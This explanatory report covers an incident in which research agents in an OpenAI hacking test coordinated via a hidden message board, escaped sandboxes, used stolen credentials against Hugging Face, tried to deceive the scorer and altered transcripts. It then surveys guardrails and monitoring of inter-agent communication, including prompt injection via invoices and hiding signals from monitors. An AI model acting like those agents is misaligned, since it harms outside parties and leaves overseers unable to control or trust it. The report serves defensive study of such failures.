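At least one agent recognised another agent's activity on Hugging Face as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Wijk and colleagues don't say how many agents refused, so there may have been more, but they conclude that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

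No agent tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others that they had no way to do it. One saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but posted the call to the message board. The agent that declined to join therefore did nothing to stop the others, and its refusal did not alert OpenAI.

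### Causes

The impossible tasks seem to have been the main trigger. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. That is more than 22%, perhaps because models solved some of them in an unintended way.

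Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning effort. The extra time gave them more chances to find the board, and the research model rarely gave up. OpenAI values persistence because long, difficult tasks require it, but in this incident it led agents with no legitimate way forward to keep looking for other ways.

Training had made this worse. During one of the runs that produced the research model, the agents increasingly probed their environment for unintended tools and were sometimes rewarded for it. OpenAI also thinks the agents learned to contact each other from training with an official collaboration tool, where working together had helped them.

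The two accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could deceive it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak, about 60% mainly wanted to learn about the scorer and about 30% wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, although an AI model classified the motives, which often overlapped. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the solutions off the internet wouldn't have removed the main reason for the attack.

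The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. The agents had worked out the expected answers within hours, but much of the effort that led to Hugging Face went into getting around the check they thought existed.

### Limits of the two investigations

The incident involved research models in a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so it doesn't show how often deployed agents would behave this way. OpenAI's preliminary tests suggest that its production guardrails make such behaviour much rarer. But other organisations could also fail to pass on a warning or to find every running copy of a model, because those failures don't depend on the test conditions.

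OpenAI investigated the incident itself, with help from the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers. It acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but its report concentrates on technical lessons. A separate review of how it handles such incidents is still under way.

Wijk and colleagues can't fill that gap because OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The investigation also excluded the earlier training incidents, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's response. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. The account of who knew what in May and June, and of the stop on 19 July, therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements.

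The outside evidence on the agents' behaviour is much stronger. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover just over 90% of the board's activity. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgement calls.

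Wijk and colleagues' records had gaps, and agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. A larger problem was that there was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues found no case of the model lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have caught it.

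The number of messages comes from a copy of the board itself, and a simple text search identified most of the agents that used it. The figure of 700 attackers and the breakdown of motives are less certain because both depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts.

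## Guardrails that limit what agents can do

Suppose a company uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent may read each invoice, compare it with the purchase order, and mark it "matched" or "query", but it is not allowed to release money. A separate payment system does that, using a credential that the agent never receives.

If the agent misreads a figure or follows instructions someone has hidden in an invoice, it can mark a false invoice as matched, hold up a genuine one, or reveal what it has read to anyone it can message. It can't pay anyone itself, so whether the company loses money depends on how the payment system treats matched invoices. If a clerk checks the order again before paying, the fault probably takes up an hour of someone's time. If the system pays every matched invoice automatically, the agent is in practice releasing money, even without permission to make payments.

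OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most serious outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is needed. For the invoice agent, that is a wrong label if a clerk checks its work and a wrong payment if nobody does. Most guardrails are meant to reduce this effect.

### Permissions and delegation

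A permission system checks each request to use a resource against what the requesting agent may do, then allows or refuses it. This requires each agent to have its own identity. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends an identity separate from that of the person who launched the agent, with permissions specific to the task. An agent that uses an employee's login can do everything the employee can, which may include approving payments.

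OpenAI describes one way to build this. When someone gives an agent a task, the system issues a token that records who asked and for what purpose. The harness exchanges that token for short-lived credentials, each limited to one resource and one kind of action. The invoice agent might receive a credential that lets it read March's invoices for an hour.

Permissions often fail because they are too coarse. Access to an accounting system may let an agent read, edit and delete records, and a software update may allow a connection that only reads data today to change it. The shared credential in OpenAI's test environment let agents write to the package server, although they were only supposed to install software from it.

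When an agent delegates work, the sub-agent should never have more authority than the agent that started it. For example, an orchestrator that can't pay invoices shouldn't be able to start a sub-agent that can. The sub-agent gets only the permissions that its subtask needs and the orchestrator already has. Its own sub-agents get a subset of those, so authority can shrink but never grow along the chain, which security engineers call attenuation.

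Attenuation controls the permissions an agent delegates, but not the requests it sends to its peers. If the invoice agent messages a payment agent "please pay invoice 4471", the payment agent makes the payment with its own permissions, so none are delegated. Its permissions check therefore has to take into account whom it is acting for. Otherwise, any agent that can message the payment agent can use its authority.

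### A fresh check at each privileged action

Permissions granted at the start of a task may be out of date or too broad by the time the agent uses them. A fresh authorisation check at that point compares current policy with the agent's identity, the person it acts for, its task and the exact action, including any amount and destination. The check then allows the action, refuses it or asks for approval.

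OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that, unlike the one above, can make payments. It notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. A guardrail that checks only the supplier and the amount could let this payment through, even though renewing commits the company to a contract nobody asked for. The guardrail would have to compare the payment with the agent's assigned task to catch it.

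That comparison is hard to automate. *AIRGuard* (2026) checks an agent's authority at each action and substantially reduces successful attacks. The remaining attacks succeeded most often because the guard did not identify the decisive step as dangerous. Such steps can look compatible with the task but go beyond what the user authorised.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) found that checking a tool's name isn't enough either. In 23 of 78 replayed decisions, the immediate action or its effect was wrong, but the task still passed its final test. The agent had used the intended tool in 22 of those 23 decisions. An invoice agent could likewise use the right tool on the wrong supplier's record.

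The check can also lapse. The paper tested a version of AttriGuard, a research defence, in which one intervention could cause later actions to skip the ordinary audit. In the affected runs, 18 of 168 privileged calls went through without that audit, though they were not necessarily successful attacks.

### Isolation

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, and rules at the network boundary determine which addresses it can contact. The invoice agent needs only the invoice store and the order database, so the rules block all other addresses. If the agent follows a planted instruction to send bank details to an outside address, the connection fails.

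The weak point is usually something the sandboxes share. According to OpenAI, on 9 July an agent took control of the machine hosting its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. The company's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through the package server, which is useful only if the sandboxes can reach it.

OpenAI is now placing high-risk code in sandboxes with two layers of network limits, one around the sandbox and one around the wider computing cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services. But it can't remove all of them, because some research tasks need software packages or information from the web. The invoice store has the same problem on a smaller scale. If other agents can write to it, they can leave messages or plant documents there for the invoice agent to read.

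### Caps on sub-agents, calls and spending

A cap limits a quantity, such as the number of sub-agents, calls per minute or money spent, and blocks further requests once the agents reach that limit. It doesn't require judging whether an action is good, so it works even when nobody understands what the agents are doing. Only action limits stopped the message that circulated among Microsoft Research's agents.

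The operator needs a cap on the whole tree of sub-agents, because a cap on how many each agent may start still lets the total multiply at every level. If each agent may start at most ten, an orchestrator can have 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 sub-agents across three levels without any agent exceeding its limit.

The same goes for rate limits. In the earlier example, 700 agents that each acted every ten seconds took 126,000 actions in half an hour. A cap of one action every ten seconds per agent would have changed nothing, while a shared cap of ten actions a second would have limited the group to 18,000.

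Caps don't prevent harm that stays below them. If the invoice agent may process 200 invoices an hour, it can still make a false match on an expensive one without reaching the limit.

### Human approval

For some actions, the harness can pause, show a person what the agent proposes, and continue only if they agree. OpenAI advises companies to show the approver the proposed effect, the resource it would change and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For example, an accountant needs to see "Replace this supplier's bank account with one in another country" rather than "Update supplier record", which tells them very little. The harness should build that description from the actual request, because a mistaken or manipulated agent may describe its action misleadingly.

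Approval protects only the step it is attached to. If an agent reads sensitive customer records and drafts a reply, approval before sending doesn't undo the reading, and the agent may have another permitted way to disclose what it read. People also stop looking closely at actions when they have to approve too many.

OpenAI's guide offers no measurements for caps, approvals or limits on delegation. There is much more experimental evidence on automated review.

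### Review by a second model

A second model can review far more actions than people can. *OSGuard* (2026) describes how this works for agents that operate a computer through its interface. The reviewing model receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the interface and the agent's proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If the action is allowed, it runs. Otherwise, the agent receives a short explanation and must propose a different action from the same state.

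Reviewing actions before they run matters because capable models sometimes recognise a danger too late. In *APEX-Harm* (2026), Claude Opus 5 asked to inspect and run a suspicious program in the same step, so its warning came after the program had run. Claude Sonnet 5 ran another program, read its source code later and then warned the user. It also denied forwarding anything, although the mailbox showed that an email had gone out.

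The reviewer can still miss what a tool does once it starts. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as to open or delete a file. In one test, a tool that was supposed to check a software fix tried to delete a system file, and AgentBouncer blocked the deletion. In its attack tests, it caught 93% of the harmful tool calls, and 73% of the calls it flagged were harmful. Defences that examined only the agent's own steps couldn't block attacks hidden inside tools without refusing most tool calls.

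False alarms tend to involve ordinary work with sensitive tools. In *StepGuard* (2026), such harmless uses accounted for 43.6% of the reviewing model's false alarms. Another 25.7% involved suspicious material that the agent had handled safely. The reviewer could rely too much on the tool's name and too little on whether the user had authorised the action. A reviewer with this weakness might constantly interrupt an invoice agent, which works with bank details all day.

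OpenAI offers this kind of review in Codex, its coding product. Another model examines each tool call that needs elevated permissions before it runs, and either blocks it or asks the user. After the July incident, OpenAI ran the reviewer on records of some of the agents' runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. This was OpenAI's own preliminary test, and flagging actions in a finished record is easier than stopping a live agent. These agents rarely gave up, so after a refusal they might have tried something the reviewer didn't catch.

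### Instructions in the system prompt

A system prompt is text the operator gives the model before any request, such as "never change a supplier's bank details". The model reads it along with the rest of its input, and nothing outside the model enforces it. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense". During the July attack, many agents wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

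Instructions can also contradict each other. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Ariel Assaraf of the observability company Coralogix imagines an agent with one rule against accessing personal data and another requiring it to answer the user's question. The operator needs to specify which rule takes precedence when the answer requires personal data, or the choice is left to the model.

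Even so, instructions may make violations much rarer. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside the scope of its ExploitGym task. With the harness and system prompt that Codex uses in production, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline, which was the rate with the simpler prompts the company uses to test research models. (Another passage in the report credits ChatGPT's harness and prompt with a similar drop.)

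This is also a preliminary result from the company's own tests. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the result doesn't show how much the wording contributed. The "less than 1%" is relative to the baseline rate, not a share of all runs. If the baseline were 20%, the new rate would be below 0.2%, a huge improvement. But among 30,000 agents, up to 60 could still break into something, and one of them could tell the others how to do it.

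### Blocking or steering

A guardrail can block an action without explanation, or it can explain the problem and suggest a safe way to continue, which is called steering. If the invoice agent tries to email a supplier's bank details, the harness might reply that these can't leave the company and that the agent can raise a query with the accounts team instead.

The security company Check Point argues that operators should usually steer agents and keep the kill switch as a last resort. The Finnish technology site ETN reports that in Check Point's own research, offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and agents finished almost as many tasks as they did with no protection. ETN gives no figures and names no published study, so the claim needs support from another source.

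*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) represents the state of the agent and its harness as database tables, follows each record as it moves between tables, and checks those movements against written rules. When the agent breaks a rule, it receives feedback specific to that rule and situation. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did with no defence.

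Guardrails can help an agent finish its work. An agent that follows planted instructions has often abandoned its real task, and feedback from a guardrail can bring it back. *ToolSafe* (2026), which gives feedback before each tool call instead of ending the task, reports this effect. The agent's new proposal also needs to be checked. In the design that *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes, the agent can refuse the request or revise its action, and the guardrail checks any revised action.

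Other tests show how much the downside can vary. *RAIL Guard* (2026) checks actions before they run and suggests corrections. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies strict rules verified with Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and also gives feedback. The tests used different tasks and attacks, so the rows below aren't a ranking.

| Guardrail | Effect on safety | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it |
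|---|---|---|
| *AgentBouncer* | Caught 93% of harmful tool calls | 71.5%, 72.9% |
| *RAIL Guard* | Safety score rose from 89.4% to 92.9% | 70.2%, 71.3% |
| *LEANGUARD* | Success of direct attacks fell from 59.9% to 2.5% | 60.2%, 24.3% |

RAIL Guard did not measurably reduce task completion, but it improved safety only slightly. (One of the paper's captions puts task completion at 34–38%, which doesn't match the figures above but also shows little change.) In 31 cases where an agent revised its plan after feedback, it never switched to a different unsafe action. With so few cases, the true rate of such switches could still be as high as about 10%.

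*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) did find agents switching attacks when it tested a guardrail that dropped suspicious actions. In five cases, blocking an action led the agent, which ran on a small model, to carry out a different attack. The guardrail still prevented many more attacks than it caused. Explaining a refusal may help avoid this problem, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

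LEANGUARD shows that a guard can stop agents from completing their tasks when its rules don't fit the work. The figures in the table leave out medical tasks, where the guard denied patient registration and completion fell to 0.3%. In travel, finance and legal tasks, completion fell to zero. Feedback didn't fix this, presumably because the rules left the agents no acceptable way to do the job. The guard also covered only tool calls. Attacks that needed no tool call, where the harm could lie in what the agent wrote, still succeeded 30.2% of the time, down from 41.0%.

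Completion rates can overstate success. In 13 of 420 live runs in *Influence Is Not Authority*, the agent passed the test for its task without producing the effect the user had authorised.

### When permitted actions add up to a forbidden result

Suppose the invoice agent works with two other agents. The records agent is allowed to update supplier details when a letter arrives, the invoice agent can match invoices to orders, and the payment agent can pay any matched invoice under £10,000 to the account on file. An attacker sends a forged letter with new bank details, and the records agent updates the file. The supplier's next genuine invoice matches its order, so the payment agent sends the money to the attacker.

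All three agents stayed within their permissions. None of them could both choose where the money went and send it, but together they could. Companies divide such duties among employees so that one may notice what another missed. Three instances of one model are more likely than three people to miss the same thing, so dividing the work among them gives less protection than it appears to.

Information can leak in a similar way. Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't send email outside the company, and another can send email but can't read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can if the first can message the second. OpenAI warns about combining these two capabilities, and advises companies to test capabilities together as well as separately. That can take a lot of testing, since 100 agents form 4,950 pairs, not counting larger groups.

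OpenAI's agents built their first message board in a similar way, using write access they already had. The failures Reid and colleagues examine include a general version of this, in which a population of agents gains capabilities that no individual agent has and that nobody approved.

One cautious response is to treat all the agents that can pass information to each other as a single agent with all their permissions, and to ask whether anyone would give one agent that much power. In the invoice example, the combined agent could change a supplier's bank details and then pay into the new account. The company could prevent this by having a person phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before the first payment to a new account.

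Another option is to attach limits to the money or the data instead of to each agent. All the payment agents could share one spending cap, and a confidential record could carry a label that stops any agent from sending it outside the company. Summers and colleagues built a form of record tracking that suggests how such labels might work. Extending it to a group of agents would mean following information through messages that agents rewrite in their own words, and the rewriting can easily lose the label.

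## What monitoring communication between agents requires

When several agents take permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result, they have usually passed something between them, such as a message, a file or a database entry. To catch this, an operator needs a record of which channels the agents use, how the agents are connected, who sent each message, what it said and what it led to. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) made an early case for such records, proposing agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

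### The channels

Developers build some channels specifically for communication between agents. An orchestrator starts a sub-agent through a delegation tool and receives the result through the same tool. Agents on different systems can use a protocol such as Agent2Agent (A2A), a common format for sending tasks and replies. The harness handles these exchanges, so it can record them fairly easily.

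Shared memory and files are harder to monitor because the writer doesn't address anyone. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, an experiment in which agents have their own computers and share a group chat. In mid-2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people kept telling them there was no list.

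The file spread the mistake without any further messages, so a chat log would show only how the mistake began. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence. That record would have shown that the file was empty and that an agent had created it.

Agents can also communicate through services that weren't designed for messaging, as they did with OpenAI's package server. Any system that one agent can write to and another can read could carry messages, including a calendar or the comments in a program. An operator can list these systems from the agents' permissions, without guessing what the agents will do. The list will be long, and it changes whenever an agent gets a new tool.

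A copy of the main message board may also be an incomplete record. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the package server, but Wijk and colleagues also found agents exchanging files through outside services, which a copy of the board couldn't capture.

### The sender

Reid and colleagues recommend a persistent identifier for each running instance, since thousands of agents may share a model and a job title. The harness or another system outside the agent's control should assign it.

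The agents on OpenAI's board chose their own names, and one took a name very similar to that of the agent that had started the board. Wijk and colleagues first thought the shared part of the two names referred to a phase of a large project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it referred to an agent.

The identifier also has to lead to a responsible person, who can explain what the agent was supposed to do and decide whether to halt it. Reid and colleagues describe several ways this can fail. Several people's agents may share one account, an agent may work for several people without recording whose task it is doing, or the company's identity system may have no field that connects an agent to an owner.

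Standard formats don't necessarily include a field for the person responsible for an agent. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for records of what software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists an identifier, a name and a version for the record of an agent's creation, but no responsible person, so the operator has to add that field.

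### The links between records

OpenTelemetry divides a trace into spans, each recording one timed step, such as a call to a model or a tool. Every span has its own identifier, a trace identifier that it shares with the rest of the job, and the identifier of its parent, the step that led to it. Anyone can follow the parents back from a harmful action to the original request.

Tracing works across several agents only if messages carry the trace identifiers. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that records a "send" span when one agent sends a message and attaches the trace information to that message. When the other agent receives it, the tool reads the trace information and records a "receive" span linked to the "send" span.

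*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that record their model and tool calls in OpenTelemetry's format. Each agent writes to its own log, so someone has to join the logs to follow a request from one agent to another. The paper notes that passing trace information over A2A would make it possible to follow the request directly.

Joining logs by time may be manageable with five agents, but it is much harder in a population like Anthropic's, where a timestamp accurate to the nearest second would match hundreds of decisions.

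Small gaps in the record also add up along a chain of messages. If the system records each message with 95% probability, and the gaps are independent, a chain of ten messages has only a 60% chance of being complete. Wijk and colleagues checked for gaps by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching their transcripts for the action that wrote each one. Operators could run the same check on their own records before an incident.

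### The interaction graph

An interaction graph represents each agent as a point and each exchange as a line between two points. Software can build the graph automatically once the records include senders, recipients and parents. Reid and colleagues recommend giving the people who oversee agents this kind of view.

The number of possible lines between agents grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. n agents form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board formed 719,400. Nobody could approve or watch that many separately. But if the graph also has a point for each shared system, 1,200 lines to the board are enough to show that all the agents used it, which makes it stand out as the system to shut down.

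The lines need a time and a direction. If one agent read a file at 10:00 and another changed it at 10:05, the change can't have influenced the first agent. By following the lines forward in time from a compromised agent, the operator can list the agents it could have affected, directly or through intermediaries, and check or halt them. The list can miss agents reached through unrecorded channels, and it may include many that received the message and ignored it.

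### The content

A graph of which agents message each other can show that two agents exchanged 50 messages, but not whether they were planning a meeting or an attack. A person or an automated monitor has to read the messages to find that out.

An investigator may need more than the messages between agents. Rod Soto of the software company Splunk traced two small agent systems and, in *Observability Challenges in Multi Agentic Environments*, sorted the records into agents' identities, the state of the job, data in transit and data at rest. Data at rest includes agents' long-term memories, which can influence a job weeks after the message that created them. The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* finds that traditional tracing doesn't fully capture memory items, the passages an agent retrieved, its reasons for calling a tool, or the messages between agents.

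### A deletion traced to its cause

Suppose an employee named Priya asks an orchestrator to free up storage space. Four other agents help. One lists old folders, one checks the company's retention policy, one deletes folders, and one writes a report. The deletion agent removes the only copy of some signed contracts. All the records share a trace identifier, and the main ones look like this:

| Record | Agent | What happened | Parent |
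|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Receives Priya's request | None |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Asks for folders that nobody has opened in two years | 1 |
| 3 | Inventory agent | Returns a list of 40 folders | 2 |
| 4 | Orchestrator | Asks which of them the company may delete | 3 |
| 5 | Policy agent | Replies that it may delete all 40 | 4 |
| 6 | Orchestrator | Tells the deletion agent to delete all 40 | 5 |
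| 7 | Deletion agent | Deletes the contracts | 6 |
| 8 | Reporting agent | Reports the space saved | 7 |

An investigator starts at record 7 and follows the parent identifiers back. The deletion agent was obeying the orchestrator, which was relying on the policy agent's reply. The policy agent had opened the retention policy, which requires contracts to be kept for ten years, so the mistake entered with its reply at record 5. The identifiers lead to that message, but the investigator has to read it to see that it was wrong. They can then halt the policy agent, look up its other replies, and leave the inventory agent running.

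Suppose the policy agent writes its answer to a shared file that nobody logs, and the orchestrator tells the deletion agent to delete whatever the file lists. The trace leads back to the orchestrator's instruction and then to the file, but any of the inventory, policy and reporting agents could have written it. The investigator has to either halt all three or guess which one did.

The policy agent's wrong answer led to the deletion, but the orchestrator is the easiest to blame because its instruction is the last recorded event before the deletion. Restarting the orchestrator would leave the policy agent giving the same wrong answer to every other job that consults it.

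Even with complete records, an operator may not find a single cause. Suppose the policy agent had said that the company could delete the contracts once the archive held a copy. The inventory agent saw an archive folder with the right name and reported that a copy existed, but the folder was empty. The orchestrator combined the two replies and went ahead with the deletion. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, where the harm comes from several steps that each looked reasonable. The operator then has to treat the group as responsible and probably halt all of it.

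### The cost of reading the records

The investigation of the July incident gives some idea of how long the reading takes. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 580 hours to read the board's 70,000 messages and files once. The transcripts are far longer, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A person would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens.

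Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits over six days, or about $300 per transcript, which includes repeating analyses as OpenAI supplied more data. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute so that they could work quickly enough. An operator who needs answers during an incident would have to arrange that capacity beforehand.

Wijk and colleagues also had to find the messages among about 20 million entries in the part of the package server that held the board. About 1.2 million of those entries were messages or fragments of files. The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times.

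Continuous monitoring can be expensive too. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 tokens for each of the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents make in a month, at an invented price of $1 per million tokens. That would cost $1 million a month.

Operators can reduce the cost by keeping only a sample, but they should sample whole traces. In the storage example, seven records connect Priya's request to the deletion. If the operator keeps a random 10% of individual records, the chance that all seven survive is one in ten million. If it keeps a random 10% of whole traces, the chance is 10%. Alternatively, operators can keep every sender, recipient, time and identifier, which take up little space, and keep the full text only for a limited time or for agents with dangerous permissions.

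### Where to record

An operator can record agents' activity in the harness, at a gateway that passes requests to the models, on the host (the machine where the agents run), or on the network. Each place misses something:

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompts, messages, tool calls and the agent responsible | What a program does after the agent starts it |
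| Gateway | Text going into and out of the model | Who wrote text the agent found in a file; programs that run without the model |
| Host | Processes, files and connections on one machine | Why something happened, and often which agent was behind it |
| Network | Which machines connected, when, and how much data they sent | Encrypted content, and messages that stay within one machine |

The harness records what each agent asked to do, which may differ from what happened. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that a request to run a command doesn't prove that the command ran. The program that a command starts may also open files or contact other machines without the harness recording it.

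A gateway that logs all of a model's input captures every message the model reads, even one from an unknown channel, because a message can influence a model only if its text enters that input. Soto recommends gateways as an interim solution because they put the records of several models in one place. In the storage example, the gateway would have logged the policy agent's answer as its model wrote it, and an investigator could find it by searching for the folder's name. But if an ordinary program read the file, the gateway wouldn't show that the deletion agent had used that answer.

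Recording on the host can fill in what programs did, but it can miss some programs and slow down the work being recorded. Wong and Chen tested a tool that checks a Linux machine at regular intervals. It detected 18 of 30 programs that ran for about 16 milliseconds when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and none when it checked every half second. The recording made three test jobs take 62% to 409% longer. These jobs mostly handled files and started other programs, so an agent that spends much of its time waiting for a model might slow down less.

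Monitoring then requires matching the host's records with the harness's. Wong and Chen's tool links a command to a process only if it finds exactly one that fits. This avoids some wrong guesses, but if the tool misses the real process and finds a similar one, it can still attribute the command to the wrong agent. A sub-agent may also share a process with the agent that started it. Wong and Chen argue that a false attribution can do more damage than an "unknown", which seems right if the result is used to choose which agent to halt.

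Agents shouldn't be able to change the operator's records of their communication, wherever the operator makes them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but couldn't rule it out. Sending each record straight to storage that no agent has the credentials to alter would largely remove that doubt.

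### Keeping messages readable

A complete record is of limited use if people can't understand it. Agents on the OpenAI board often wrote in dense strings of capitals, abbreviations and task names. Wijk and colleagues found many entries hard to interpret without a lot of context. Writing like this can make monitoring harder even if the agents aren't trying to hide anything.

Operators can require structured handoffs, in which each message has fields for the sender, the recipient, the task, its purpose and the relevant background. A reviewer can then follow a job without reading every message in full. The contents of the fields may still be inaccurate, and agents in different companies may use a word like "authorised" differently.

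Another method is to have a separate model paraphrase each message before delivery. Researchers have found that models can hide signals in ordinary-looking text, and paraphrasing removes many but not all of them. Paraphrasing can also change an account number or drop a condition, so exact values should go in structured fields that the paraphrasing model does not change.

An agent's chain of thought can help explain a message because it may contain the reason the agent sent it. It isn't always an accurate account of how the model reached its decision, but Reid and colleagues consider it one of the best tools available, partly because models can't solve some tasks without writing out certain steps. They warn that training for performance could gradually replace readable reasoning with something more efficient.

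Training a model against a monitor could make its messages less readable faster. Suppose an agent gains one point in training for breaking a rule and loses two whenever a monitor flags its messages. If the monitor flags 90% of messages that describe the plan openly, breaking the rule openly earns 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 points on average. If the monitor flags only 20% of vaguely worded messages, breaking the rule and writing vaguely earns 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. Obeying the rule earns zero, so training favours breaking it and writing vaguely. The operator would see fewer alarms and might conclude that the agents had improved.

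A penalty of ten points would make obedience the better choice, but only until the model found wording that the monitor flagged less than 10% of the time. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping both monitor scores and the content of agents' messages out of any training reward. Developers who do this lose a direct way to train against bad behaviour, but their monitor keeps working.

The July incident is a small piece of evidence for this approach. Many agents wanted to alter the records of their actions, but they seemed uninterested in disguising their chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest as one possible explanation that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the agents may not have learned to worry about anyone reading them.

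### Privacy and trade secrets

Message logs contain whatever the agents were working on, which may include medical details, passwords or unreleased software. An older edition of the standard, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any software that captures prompts to let users turn this off, partly for privacy. Under the more recent conventions for agents, content is not recorded unless the operator turns recording on. A company that keeps the default settings could trace the deleted contracts to record 5 but could not read that record's content.

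Monitoring systems can store less text. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection* can store a cryptographic fingerprint of a prompt, a short code computed from the text. Investigators can compare fingerprints to check whether two prompts were identical, even if neither prompt was stored, but changing a single letter produces a different fingerprint. Reid and colleagues also describe systems in which agents handle placeholders instead of real names or account numbers, and a trusted program fills in the real values at the end, so the message logs contain less information that could leak.

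A monitor can leak information. Reid and colleagues cite research in which models revealed private information in about 40% of summaries of meetings between several parties, even when told to protect it. A monitor that summarises messages from several clients has a similar task, so its summaries need the same access limits as the messages.

These problems are harder when the agents belong to different organisations. Suppose a retailer's agent negotiates a price with a supplier's agent. The retailer's logs may include the highest price it would pay, and the supplier's logs the lowest it would accept. Neither company would want to share its logs, and a marketplace that recorded both agents' chains of thought would hold both prices. Each company therefore keeps its own logs, and a trace ends where a message passes from one company to the other.

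As a reasonable compromise, the companies could exchange trace and sender identifiers with each message and keep their internal records private. A contract could specify when each company must disclose its records for a particular trace, for example after a disputed payment. On the open internet, there may be no such contract.

Organisations might also share warning signs without sharing the messages. Reid and colleagues point to a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Payments are much more uniform than agents' messages, so the method may not transfer easily.

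The law doesn't settle what agents may pass on. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act doesn't adequately protect personal data when agents carry it from one part of a person's life to another, such as from a private conversation to work.

### Standards and their adoption

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the closest thing to a common format, but they are unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, traces how they have changed. An early design recorded each message as a separate event, so long conversations produced many entries that were hard to search, and the project changed it. Later versions added a type of span for starting a whole workflow and covered the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools.

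The OpenTelemetry project moved its GenAI conventions to their own repository in June 2026, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). On 21 August, they were still marked "Development" and had no official release there. Companies can use them now, but names and fields may change.

The coding agent Claude Code already sets many of the standard fields itself, according to documentation from Honeycomb, which sells observability software. Honeycomb can also convert records that use other field names. In September 2026, Wong and Chen checked the documentation of five tracing products, including LangSmith and Langfuse. All five record the structure of an agent's work, but none documents built-in, independent monitoring of what happens on the host.

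Projects that invent their own fields create work for everyone who reads the records. In *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a developer describes this problem in Drupal, software for building websites. Drupal's AI tools linked agents and sub-agents through undocumented labels, so every dashboard had to infer the links separately. When the project added a new kind of label, no existing dashboard could read it.

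Soto writes that no widely adopted or ratified format covers records of communication between agents for security purposes. Reid and colleagues note that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging the full chain of actions and handoffs. But a company can keep such a log and still be unable to reconstruct an incident from it. Reid and colleagues suggest testing this by giving reviewers a sample of finished jobs, asking them to work out what happened and where someone could have intervened, and measuring how long they take and which handoffs they miss.

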